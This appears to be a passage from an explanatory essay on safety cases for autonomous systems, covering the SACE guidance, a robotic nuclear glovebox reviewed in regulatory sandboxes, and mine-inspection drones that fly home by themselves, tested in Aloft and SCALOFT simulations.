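*The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid and colleagues, places these methods within a set of five processes. SACE covers the whole system, while the older AMLAS guidance covers components that use machine learning. Two kinds of analysis come between them. One looks for errors in the machine's picture of its surroundings, and the other looks for decisions that would be bad even if that picture were perfect. The article puts the 2022 decision analysis in the second group, although its tables also include cases where the machine has misread its surroundings. The fifth process covers ethics and social acceptability and helps determine what counts as acceptably safe.

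The methods give some support to the article's main claim that autonomy adds to established safety processes rather than overturning them. Decision analysis uses HAZOP, and SACE draws on ARP 4754A, the aircraft guide from Osborne's avionics study. Engineers still have to look for any single failure that could cause an accident.

The additions are substantial, though, and the authors designed them to fit existing processes, so the fit is not evidence that the combination is enough to make a system safe. They concede that their approach is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs. At the time, they also had less experience with SACE than with AMLAS.

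The article also considers shared control, which the 2022 paper left out to concentrate on machines without human oversight. McDermid and colleagues prefer to analyse how a particular system divides the work between person and machine, and what risks result. They doubt that grading systems by their level of autonomy, as many standards do, is useful, because a partly automated car may be riskier than a fully automated one if the driver has to supervise it and take over at short notice.

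### The Puddle Problem

Osborne compared human and machine decisions more directly in the talk he prepared for the BCS conference. His abstract mentions human attributes that we can reasonably expect machines to emulate, others that we should not require of them, and aspects of decision-making in which machines are already better than people.

Osborne planned to explore this through the "Puddle Problem", a hypothetical situation. He would compare how a person and a machine reach a decision in it, and ask what data, information and knowledge the machine needs to decide safely. The abstract does not describe the situation or specify which attributes belong in which group. The 2022 paper had already used water on the floor as an example of a danger that an office robot might not be aware of.

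The talk was to present the first part of a research project. White Rose Research Online listed no paper on the Puddle Problem in December 2025. Judging by the abstract, the project seems to go beyond the 2022 analysis, which classifies a decision mainly by its outcome. A robot can avoid a blind corner by luck, so anyone who has to trust its later decisions will also want to know how it made that one.

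## Reports from nuclear robots and mine-inspection drones

Osborne first tried his methods for autonomous systems on delivery robots in a university building, where a mistake might cause a minor injury or damage a parcel. In 2024 he co-wrote two reports that apply SACE in more dangerous places, one to a robot that handles nuclear material and the other to a drone that has to find its own way out of a mine.

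### A robot in a glovebox

A glovebox is a sealed compartment with gloves built into its wall, so a worker can handle radioactive material without releasing it. Phillip Mulvana, Lacey-Jo Marsland, Tom Boden, Guy Burroughes, Hawkins and Osborne describe a robotic version in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (2024). The stock of nuclear material is growing, and there are too few trained people to deal with it. A robot with AI could help prepare and process the material, and could work continuously.

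The authors used SACE to write an example safety case for the robot's initial design. This is a sensible time to start, because changing a drawing costs far less than rebuilding a contaminated box. But a safety case at this stage can only support claims about the design, and evidence of how the finished robot behaves has to come later.

Hawkins and Osborne had also co-written SACE, so their team could ask them about any unclear passage. Their report can show that a team with expert help could apply the guidance to a real nuclear project, but it is weak evidence that another team could do so with the published text alone. To find out whether SACE works better than the alternatives, someone would have to apply another method to the same robot. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) presents a safety case for a robot with AI on a British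 nuclear site, but the robot is hypothetical.

The published records name Osborne as one of the six authors without describing his part.

The approach also attracted interest outside York. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Hume, 2024), a set of slides from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, presents a "first of a kind" safety case for an autonomous glovebox and then introduces SACE. The glovebox belonged to RAICo, a British collaboration on robotics and AI for nuclear sites, and is probably the one Osborne and his co-authors worked on.

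### The strength of the arm

Mulvana and colleagues offered their safety case to a "regulatory sandbox" at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator. In a sandbox, regulators and companies discuss how a new technology could meet the rules, but the regulator does not approve anything.

The ONR and the Environment Agency had piloted the idea in 2023 with two uses of AI, one of them a robotic glovebox. The consultancy Adelard wrote the pilot's mock safety cases, according to the regulators' *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*. The findings show what a safety case for such a robot has to address, but because Adelard wrote the safety cases, they are not an assessment of SACE or Osborne's work.

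In the pilot's example, a robot would take over from technicians who process a highly radioactive material by hand. The main hazards are harm to the operator and a leak, which would create a large amount of radioactive waste. The participants considered two ways of using the robot. A person could control the arms remotely while the AI resisted dangerous movements, or the robot could do whole tasks by itself under remote supervision.

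The arms themselves could cause a leak if a fault drove one into the wall. The participants did not think anyone could yet put a reliability figure on an AI component to show that it would almost never command such a movement. They also worried that such a figure would encourage the wrong behaviour.

Their main proposal, for a robot working by itself, was to replace the glovebox with a container that could withstand any force the arm might exert in a fault. They also discussed using a weaker arm. Suppose the arm can push with at most 300 newtons and the wall can withstand 600. The engineers then have to justify those two figures, and the AI's error rate matters much less. They would still have to allow for tools, because a sharp point can pierce a wall that would survive a blunt blow.

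A stronger box does not solve every problem. Participants asked whether a strong robot could change the form of the material and so raise the risk of criticality, an unintended nuclear chain reaction. They also asked whether the robot had a safe state at all, since an arm that stops may still be holding something it could drop. They concluded that the system should put itself into a safe state if the AI fails and give the operator enough time to decide what to do.

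The participants were also concerned about small changes in the surroundings. Motors age and lighting varies, so an AI system that worked in the factory may behave differently on site. They therefore suggested moving some acceptance tests from the factory to the site, which fits Osborne and Hawkins's emphasis on the operating context. The participants also recommended locking the algorithm and controlling any changes to it, and doubted that anyone could justify a system that kept learning while it did safety-related work.

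According to the University of York, Hawkins later led the AID project on a robotic arm that helps clean up old, contaminated gloveboxes. The arm uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. This does not necessarily conflict with the pilot's advice, because the learning can finish before the arm enters service. The university names Calum Imrie and Ioannis Stefanakos as the other researchers and does not mention Osborne.

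Osborne and his co-authors hoped that their example would help establish "a new paradigm" for nuclear safety cases. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing*, published in April 2026, still found only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in safety-related functions. By then, ONR had run a second sandbox, to which the CfAA contributed, on two systems that interpret images. ONR identified no fundamental reason why either system would be incompatible with existing regulation, though this was not a formal regulatory position.

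### A mine after blasting

The other report comes from ASUMI, a project on the safety of drones (unpiloted aerial vehicles, or UAVs) that inspect mines. The University of York's *Assuring the Safety of UAVs for Mine Inspection (ASUMI)* lists as partners an underground laboratory at Boulby, on the north-east coast of England, and the mine that houses it. The team planned to test several drones in the laboratory at York and then work in the mine.

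In 2023 the project also helped run a competition in which 34 people from York and Oxford, in five teams, designed a way for a drone to return home safely and wrote a safety case for it. Oxford Robotics Institute's *UAV Hackathon* describes a working salt and potash mine in detail for the competitors. Miners first dig tunnels about eight metres wide and five high, then blast caverns 10 to 15 metres long out of the sides. The caverns have no roof support, and the blasting damages the support in the main tunnel, so nobody may go in. Surveyors need to measure how much material has come out, so they fly a drone in from just outside the danger area.

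The air in the mine is above 30°C and full of salt dust, which sticks to the propellers, covers the sensors and hides the drone from its pilot. Bolts, cables and netting hang from the roof, and the drone has no satellite signal to navigate by. Staff turn off the main ventilation during flights because the draught is so strong, but methane can build up quickly without the ventilation to dilute it.

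The pilot may lose contact as soon as the drone turns a corner. In an open field the drone could then land, but in the mine a damaged battery could ignite methane, and nobody could safely fetch the drone. It therefore has to fly back by itself to its starting point, which is close to people and heavy machinery, so this safety function can itself put people at risk.

### Finding the way home

*ASUMI* (Hodge, Lewinska and colleagues, 2024), a flyer for a workshop in Leiden, describes a safety case for this return flight. Osborne is one of its four authors, but the flyer does not identify their individual contributions. It lists three hazards: the drone may fly too close to something and damage it, damage itself in a collision, or cause a fire or explosion.

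The list is rough, because flying too close is a hazard in the usual sense but a collision or an explosion is closer to the harm itself. Engineers need to identify the earlier state while they can still prevent the accident. The list also leaves out people, although the authors say the return flight must keep mine workers safe.

The safety case has five parts. The team analyses the hazards, derives and implements safety requirements, looks for failures that depend on one another, tests the system, and checks the safety work itself. Dependent failures matter in a mine because the same dust could block a camera's view and slow a rotor.

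Following SACE, Hodge and colleagues used a small commercial drone, in the laboratory and in simulation, to gather evidence that the system met its requirements. The example shows that SACE's developers could use it to organise a safety case for a flying machine as well as a wheeled one. They give no test results, so the example doesn't show how safe the drone was.

Osborne's colleagues give more detail in related papers that he did not co-write. In *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments*, Ryan, Badyal and colleagues (2024), including Hodge and Lewinska, describe what seems to be one competition team's work. Their main concern was that the drone would fly into a wall or a stationary object.

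They first reasoned that because the drone had just flown in without hitting anything, the same route should take it out again. Their software recorded the pilot's commands and, when the signal failed, tried to carry them out in reverse.

Reversing the commands does not guarantee the same path, however, because dust on a propeller, a draught or a small sensor error can make the drone drift. If a drone in the middle of an eight-metre-wide tunnel flew four degrees off course without correction, it would reach the wall after about 57 metres.

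To deal with drift, the team required the drone to check its position against features of the mine and the reflective survey markers on the roof. It also had to steer round objects in its path. If it could find no route home, it had to go to the nearest marker and hover, then land if contact had not returned before its operating time ran out. The mine's staff were also required not to add or move objects in the area during a flight.

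The team also examined the software with guide words, much as Osborne and his colleagues had done for office robots. For "omission", they asked what would happen if a command were missing from the recorded route. A drone that skipped one turn could fly straight into a wall. They required the software to timestamp each command, check that the sequence made sense, and make the drone hover if its status was uncertain.

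The survey markers were a difficult remedy to use. The drone's camera faced forwards, so pictures from the flight in would not match the view on the way out. More equipment would add weight and shorten flights already limited to about 15 minutes. Reflective markers also make it hard to judge distance from an image, and the newly blasted side tunnels had no markers. The team left these problems for future work.

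### Tests in simulation

Ryan and colleagues tested the first version of their software in simulation, where they found and fixed a logic error that had stopped the drone from reversing its commands. They also saw the drone drift, which strengthened the case for using markers. They did not test the markers, obstacle avoidance or emergency landing in simulation, because they had not yet built those requirements into the software model.

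A more basic weakness was that the simulation did not detect collisions with the tunnel walls, one of the accidents the team most wanted to prevent. It also left out unexpected draughts, and identical runs could give different results. Extensive tests in the real mine were impractical because they would disrupt work and wear out equipment. The team concluded that simulation was useful early on but might provide only limited assurance for a mature design. The flyer's statement about evidence is therefore better read as an aim than as proof that the drone was safe.

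*Aloft* (Imrie, Howard and colleagues, 2024) describes another simulation, which ASUMI helped to fund. Hawkins, Hodge and Lewinska are among the co-authors. The researchers built two slightly different mock mines and scanned them with a laser to make virtual copies. A developer can adjust a drone's software in one mine and then test it in the other, which it has not encountered.

In their example, the drone slows down when its camera detects a person and stays slow for the rest of the flight, in case the person has only moved out of view. In a sample run with a person present, the drone detected them after 13.6 seconds and got home after 57.35 seconds. Without a person, it got home after 35.1 seconds. If the two runs were alike until the detection, the rest of the journey took about twice as long with the person present. Slowing down makes a collision less dangerous but uses more battery,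 and a flat battery is also a hazard.

Imrie and colleagues give only one time for each situation and no collision figures. The precaution also works only if the drone detects the person, and a missed detection is the kind of case that Osborne's decision analysis is meant to find.

York researchers have since used Aloft for more systematic tests. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) describes a method for generating varied test cases and detecting safety violations. Proma, a doctoral student, explains in *Making Autonomous Drones Safer Through Situation Coverage based Safety Testing* (2025) that the method follows SACE, which involves checking whether the tests cover enough of the situations a machine may meet. The first version combines five yes-or-no conditions into 32 situations: whether it is dark, a person is nearby, an obstacle is in the way, a point on the route is close to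 a wall, and the drone has to turn a corner. The program picks situations at random and records any collision or failure to slow down near a person.

To check the method, the researchers added faults, such as a delay in recognising a person and an error that made the drone overshoot its destination. Proma reports that SCALOFT detected the safety violation in each case. This is evidence that the tests can reveal a dangerous drone, which engineers need to know before they trust a test that finds no violations. Such a test would still reveal little about how the drone copes with dust or draughts, which are not among the five conditions. The tests also treat darkness as either present or absent, which is crude given the results of Osborne and Hawkins's lighting tests on office robots. Proma plans to add more conditions and make the simulator more realistic.
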